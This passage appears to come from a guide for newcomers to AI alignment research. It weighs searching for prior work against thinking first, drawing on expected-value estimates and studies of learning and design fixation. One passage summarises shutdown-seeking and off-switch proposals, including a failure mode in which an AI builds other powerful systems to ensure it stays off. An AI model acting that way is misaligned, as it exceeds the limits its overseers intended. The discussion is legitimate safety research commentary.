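As a rough guide, a search is worthwhile if it saves more time on average than it takes. The average saving is *p* × *d* × *W* hours, where *p* is the chance that prior work makes the piece pointless, *d* is the chance that a search would find that work, and *W* is the number of hours at stake.

Suppose a project would take 40 hours, with *p* = 0.3 and *d* = 0.7. A search then saves 0.3 × 0.7 × 40 = 8.4 hours on average, so spending two or three hours on it is clearly worthwhile. These numbers are only illustrative. Here *d* is close to the 72% that Ding and colleagues measured for the best agent, and *p* lies between Gupta and Pruthi's two figures for copied AI-written work, but nobody seems to have measured either for newcomers' alignment posts. For the ideas on Wentworth's list, *p* is probably much higher.

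The benefit of searching is less clear for a short post. If the post takes two hours to write and a 15-minute search has a 40% chance of finding the prior work, the search saves an expected 0.3 × 0.4 × 2 = 0.24 hours, or about 14 minutes, which is slightly less than the search takes. But if 200 readers would each spend five minutes on the post, they would spend almost 17 hours in total. Counting their time raises the expected saving to about 2.2 hours.

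The same approach can help someone decide when to stop searching. In the 40-hour example, suppose a two-hour search had a 70% chance of finding prior work if any existed, and it found nothing. The chance that such work exists falls from 30% to about 11%. If a third hour would raise *d* only from 0.7 to 0.75, it has about a 2% chance of finding something and saves about 46 minutes on average, which is less than the hour it takes. This calculation leaves out some benefits of searching, since a search can improve a piece without making it pointless.

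### What to do with a hit

If the earlier work already contains the idea and its main argument, and the newcomer has nothing to add, it is usually best to drop the post. The newcomer can still ask a question about the earlier work, perhaps in the open thread.

A newcomer with a new argument or new evidence can credit the earlier work and concentrate on the addition. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) does this with the old proposal of giving an AI the goal of being shut down. It credits two earlier groups near the beginning, then discusses how the proposal might work. The AI's main goal would be to get itself shut down, but people would make that hard to achieve and give it a second goal to pursue if it failed. If the AI were more powerful than expected, it would switch itself off. The paper also discusses ways this could go wrong, such as an AI that first builds other powerful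 systems to make sure it stays off.

Sometimes an old objection no longer applies, and the author then needs to name it and say what has changed. Nayebi's design, for example, doesn't depend on the machine staying unsure of the goal, because it makes deference a separate objective that takes priority over the task. A newcomer with a similar answer should explain it early in the post, because informed readers will be looking for it.

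If the new idea only looks like the old one, the author should explain the difference so that readers can judge whether it matters. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) revisits the off-switch game and explains what was wrong with an earlier version of it. That version represented an irrational person as someone who tries to get the worst outcome, and the machine never learned what the person wanted. In the new model, the person reasons as well as their limited abilities allow.

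### Why citing earlier work is not enough

An author can cite prior work without having understood it. In 2022, alignment researcher Lawrence Chan pushed for LessWrong and Alignment Forum posts to have substantial related work sections describing what others have done and how the new work differs. In April 2026, he explained why he had become less enthusiastic about the idea.

Chan originally thought that many people on LessWrong were repeating academic work or would have benefited from knowing it, and that having to explain how their own work differed would make them read at least some of it. He also wanted to recruit academics to AI safety and get them to engage with good research done outside universities, and he thought following academic customs would help. Some people objected that they would have to share credit with academics, or that academia had nothing to offer them. Chan found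 these objections silly. He thought the academic literature rarely had the exact answer but often had useful ideas, and that a good related work section often explained why the existing work was bad.

By 2026, AI safety had become more academic, so Chan saw less need to push people in that direction. He had also lost faith in the sections. After reviewing papers for machine learning conferences, he thought many authors badly misrepresented the work they cited or had read only the abstracts. The requirement made them learn some names but rarely led them to search systematically, and language models had made it possible to write the section with even less reading.

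Chan also came to think that knowing the literature was much harder than he had assumed, because there are so many papers and most researchers are right to spend most of their time on their own work. Junior researchers often care about earlier work but don't know how to read a paper quickly or check that they have understood it. Chan now thinks it would help more to teach them those skills or write literature reviews for them. He still thinks it is valuable for researchers to know broadly what others are doing on their topic.

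The off-switch paper shows what an abstract can leave out. Its abstract includes the conclusion that an appropriate level of uncertainty about a machine's objectives leads to safer designs, but the warning about machines with other sources of information appears only in the body. Someone who had read only the abstract could cite the paper correctly and still post an idea with a problem already discussed in the paper.

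## When to think first and read afterwards

Some alignment researchers deliberately work on a problem alone, sometimes for weeks, and look up earlier work only once they have ideas of their own. They hope to understand the problem better, avoid anchoring (getting stuck on the first approach they read about), and bring more variety to the field.

### Understanding

Wentworth once spent about a month on 3-SAT, a famously hard problem in computer science. A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and the task is to find out whether all of them can hold at once. Nobody should expect to find a fast general method in a month, but someone who has tried knows where the obvious methods fail, so they can see what a published technique is for.

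MIRI's *Alignment Research Field Guide* warns against treating research as "study, then contribute", because there is always more to study. It recommends listing questions, picking the most interesting one, and writing down everything that might be relevant. It advises readers who are sure that their first five ideas are wrong to write them down anyway and try to make them work, to find out what goes wrong. The guide accepts reading papers, as long as people keep track of what they themselves do and don't know how to do.

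Shah agrees that working from first principles builds intuition, but thinks it takes too much time for most purposes. The disagreement is about how much an hour of struggling with a problem teaches compared with an hour of reading.

Education researchers have studied a similar question. In 2021 Tanmay Sinha and Manu Kapur of ETH Zurich combined 53 studies containing 166 comparisons between students who tried to solve problems about a new concept before having a lesson on it and students who had the lesson first. Kapur concludes that it is better to "first puzzle over a problem" (quoted in World Economic Forum, 2021).

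The students who tried first scored 0.36 standard deviations higher on tests of understanding and of applying the concept elsewhere (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.51). If the scores follow a bell curve, the average student who tried first did better than about 64% of those who had the lesson first. The order made no clear difference on tests of carrying out a procedure (−0.03 standard deviations).

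These results support making a short attempt and then reading. Both groups had the lesson, and the studies typically lasted hours or days, so they don't show whether to spend a month on 3-SAT. The benefit was also larger when the teacher built the lesson on the students' own solutions, which isn't possible in a published paper.

Sinha and Kapur found that teaching first worked slightly better for children in grades two to five and for general skills such as designing a fair experiment. They suggest that students learning a general skill may not find out that an attempt has failed. Newcomers to alignment often have the same problem, because a plan for controlling a future AI system can look fine until someone raises an objection.

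The evidence has other limits. About three quarters of the comparisons involved mathematics or physics, and few involved professionals. Sinha and Kapur searched among articles that cited Kapur's own work on "productive failure", the theory they were testing. They also mention a 2020 study suggesting that the benefit may shrink as the material gets more complex. Correcting for publication bias raised their estimate to 0.87, but the correction uses only statistically significant results, so 0.36 seems the safer figure.

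A newcomer who wants to try a problem before reading probably doesn't need to wait for a mentor. *From problem-solving to sensemaking* (2021) combined 118 comparisons of ways to prepare students for a lesson and found no significant difference between solving problems with and without help.

### Anchoring

Alex Turner, who posts as turntrout, used to start by staring at a problem and ignoring existing thinking as much as possible, and believed this had prevented anchoring. Turner also expected earlier work to be confused and unhelpful, which seemed reasonable in a field as young as alignment but wouldn't be in physics. For example, Turner decided almost instantly that "responsibility for outcomes" has no simple core concept, without looking at the many philosophy papers on it.

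Turner later added a disclaimer that, as of 2024, this no longer accurately described how he worked. The field also has far more literature now, so a newcomer needs a better reason to assume that none of it will help.

Some famous scientists have advised thinking about a problem before reading other people's solutions. According to one LessWrong commenter, Geoffrey Hinton said in his Turing Award lecture that new graduate students should spend months trying to solve a problem before reading the literature. Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs, advised people who want new thoughts to get the problem reasonably clear and then refuse to look at any answers until they have thought it through. He still wanted people to keep up with their field, but more to learn what the problems are than to find solutions. The method worked for both men, and we hear less from people who spent months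 rediscovering known results.

To address the worry about anchoring, Shah says people should learn to question assumptions while they read. They will need this skill anyway, since even someone who thinks first has to read eventually.

Psychologists and design researchers have studied this kind of anchoring as "design fixation". Crilly and Coimbra Cardoso (2017), in *Where next for research on fixation, inspiration and creativity in design?*, describe the original experiments, which David Jansson and Steven Smith published in 1991. Student designers worked alone on tasks such as a bicycle rack for a car, a measuring cup for blind people and a spill-proof coffee cup. Some also saw a picture of an existing solution with deliberate flaws. They tended to repeat its main features, including the flaws, even when told to avoid particular ones. Jansson and Smith also tested professional engineers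 in one experiment, according to *Idea fixation in design*.

Purcell, Williams and colleagues (1993) report in *Fixation Effects* that earlier attempts to reproduce the effect had largely failed. In their own experiment, they found clear fixation when designers from the original discipline saw the original picture, but none with designers from other disciplines or with a different picture. *Exposure effects in design idea generation* credits this group with the finding that designers fixate only on examples that use principles from their own expertise.

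If that is right, a newcomer's old field may anchor them more than alignment papers do. Wentworth's list of common first ideas fits this, since people from machine learning tend to propose more machine learning. Thinking first can't remove that anchor, but reading something unfamiliar might.

Examples can also help. Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan (2015), in *Fixation or inspiration?*, combined 43 design studies and found that people who saw examples produced ideas in fewer categories, but their ideas were more novel. Ideas that copied more from the examples also tended to be higher quality. The benefits were larger when people saw fewer and less common examples. Someone worried about anchoring may therefore do better to start with one unusual paper than with ten similar ones.

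The evidence on when to look at examples is mixed. Kulkarni, Dow and Klemmer (2014), in *Early and Repeated Exposure to Examples Improves Creative Work*, asked 81 people to draw animals for an Earth-like alien planet. Seeing examples early or repeatedly made the drawings more creative, while seeing them late did not. But Tseng and colleagues found that examples from distant fields helped people more if they had already worked on the problem for a while.

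In *Providing Timely Examples Improves the Quantity and Quality of Generated Ideas*, Siangliulue, Chan and colleagues gave people 15 minutes to invent products that used a screen made of fabric. They analyzed results from 97 people in four groups.

| When people saw examples | Average number of ideas |
|---|---|
| Never | 10.9 |
| When they asked | 10.9 |
| After 30 seconds without typing | 13.8 |
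| Every three minutes | 8.8 |

Only the difference between 13.8 and 8.8 was statistically significant. The people who asked for examples had the most novel ideas, which seems to favor reading when you feel ready. But Siangliulue and colleagues removed seven of the 26 people in that group because they asked for examples once or never. The remaining 19 may have been more engaged than the people in the other groups.

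Following Shah's advice to question assumptions may take more than a general intention to read critically. In another fixation study, Evangelia Chrysikou and Robert Weisberg found that warning people about an example's flaws didn't keep them from repeating the flaws unless they were also told to avoid them. Jansson and Smith saw fixation even with such instructions. It might work better to write down a paper's main assumptions and try to solve the problem without one of them. For the off-switch game, a reader could drop the assumption that the machine learns about the goal only from the person's decision.

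It is hard to know how far these findings apply to research. Crilly and Coimbra Cardoso complain that most fixation studies cover only the early stage of coming up with ideas, usually for physical products, and that researchers in the field have seldom been critical of their own methods. Designers in these studies see a picture and start sketching within minutes, whereas researchers spend months on a problem, read conflicting papers, and get criticism from colleagues, all of which could weaken the effect. But a researcher who adopts a bad assumption may keep it for years. The studies make anchoring a plausible worry, but they don't measure how much it harms alignment researchers' work.

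### Variety

Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, argued that newcomers should think about a topic before reading about it, for the good of the field. People start with different intuitions and notice different evidence, but once they have understood a topic in somebody else's terms, they find it harder to see in other ways. A newcomer who reads first therefore misses a chance to invent a new way of thinking about it.

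Grace acknowledged that most of these attempts would fail, so each newcomer might do better to continue the existing work, even if the field benefits when everyone tries something new. Grace thought that those who succeeded would be rewarded with status and enjoyment, but was not confident about the conclusion. MIRI similarly writes in its guide that it wants the field to be "full of explorers, not exploiters".

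This argument depends on newcomers having different ideas, and in Wentworth's experience they mostly don't. MIRI also tells readers at the start of its guide that dozens or even hundreds of similar people will probably reason as they do, and it recommends choosing the policy that would be best if all of them followed it.

Suppose 100 newcomers from machine learning each plan to think alone for four weeks, or 400 weeks in total. If Wentworth's guess is right, about 75 of them will start with the idea of training an AI to help align AI. If everyone checks after one week whether their idea is a common one, and those 75 start reading while the other 25 continue, the group spends 75 + 25 × 4 = 175 weeks thinking alone. Some of the 75 might have found something new in the remaining three weeks, but they can still do so after reading the standard objections.

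One user of the Effective Altruism Forum defended uninformed posts by pointing out that a group of programs, each trained on part of the data, can often predict better than a single program trained on all of it. A later comment showed how this can go wrong with the example of a crowd guessing the weight of a large object that only a few experts know is hollow. Most of the crowd will guess too high, and asking more people doesn't help because they make the same mistake.

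Thinking first probably adds the most variety when the newcomer knows something that most alignment researchers don't. One LessWrong commenter thinks that people come up with new ideas when they have a unique combination of facts, which makes an idea look obvious to them but strange to everyone else. A nuclear safety inspector or an auction designer is more likely to have such a combination than a recent computer science graduate who has read a few popular articles about AI risk.

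### Leaving the references to commenters

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, argues more practically that people have limited time to divide between understanding earlier thinkers and working out the right answer. He thinks it is "nuts" to say that they must finish all the reading before they earn the right to think. He often works on a question while assuming that he is probably reinventing something, because searching for the earlier work isn't worth his time. If someone then posts that work in the comments, he is grateful and doesn't think anything has gone wrong.

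Byrnes is right that nobody can read everything first, but Shah doesn't ask for that either. The harder question is whether to do even a short search, and the hours that readers lose on a redundant post are a reason to do one. Byrnes also has readers who know the literature and want to respond to him. A newcomer's post may get no comment pointing out earlier work, or get one only after most people have read the post and taken the idea to be new.

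With AI tools, a first search can now take only minutes, so Byrnes's argument is stronger against tracking down every reference than against searching at all.

Searching first can have drawbacks. One LessWrong user described researching heavily before expressing a view, and often losing interest before writing anything. The user also worried that the reading had overwritten subtle parts of the original idea without their noticing. Writing the idea down before searching would protect it, though the user admitted to rarely doing this.

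Rediscovering an idea in private harms no one else, but publishing it as new wastes readers' time and denies credit to the people who published it first. Someone who doesn't want to search for earlier work can say at the top of the post that they haven't, and ask for references.

### Choosing an order

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, recommends thinking about the problem first, then reading everything relevant, and then combining the two. People can shorten the thinking if they don't understand how the problem is stated or why anyone would ask it, or if the answer may depend on data they haven't seen.

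Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, liked this order but said that people skip the reading or combine it badly with their own thinking. The second mistake is harder to notice. For instance, the commenter with the "balance of powers" idea could read about debate, add three citations, and leave the original argument unchanged. To combine the two properly, they would need to work out which parts of the idea are already in the debate literature, which objections apply to their version, and whether anything is left.

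Kosoy and Shah disagree less if the thinking is short. When prior work makes a project pointless, any time spent on it before the search is lost, apart from what the person learned. The earlier formula gives the average loss if the hours of thinking replace the hours at stake. The middle column below uses the same illustrative figures as before. The last column raises the chance that such work exists from 30% to 90%, which might be right for one of the common first ideas.

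| Time spent thinking first | Average loss for a typical idea | Average loss for a common first idea |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 13 minutes | 38 minutes |
| 8 hours | 1.7 hours | 5 hours |
| 40 hours | 8.4 hours | 25 hours |
| 160 hours | 34 hours | 101 hours |

Someone who thinks for an hour before reading loses little time even if the idea is almost certainly old, but a month is a lot of time to lose unless they mainly want to learn.

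Someone who mainly wants to learn can reinvent things deliberately. A problem with a published answer is a good choice, because the answer will show them where their attempt failed. For example, they could spend an afternoon trying to design a machine that accepts being switched off, then read the off-switch paper and its critics. They can also practice finding flaws. In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core*, tsvibt suggests breaking five alignment proposals, then coming up with one or two and breaking those too, along with some from the literature. The same post tells newcomers to study what others have learned but defer to them as little as possible.

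There is little reason to think alone for long before writing a quick post. One researcher on the Effective Altruism Forum sometimes spends 15 to 60 minutes sketching a rough model of a question before reading the literature, and finds that this helps them ask the right questions. A newcomer could do the same, keep the sketch, and run a short search before writing the post.

A long project calls for several rounds of thinking and reading, and the best way to start depends on the kind of work. In the same forum discussion, another researcher considered thinking first more valuable in theoretical work than in applied work, but warned that someone could waste two weeks on a problem they could have solved in an afternoon with the right review article. For a theoretical project, a day or two of thinking seems reasonable before a serious search, and the search should come before committing months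 to the project. For an experimental project, it is often better to start from a paper. *How I think about my research process* suggests replicating and extending an existing one, especially for people without a mentor. By replicating it, they learn which results hold up, and can then look for a question that the paper left open.
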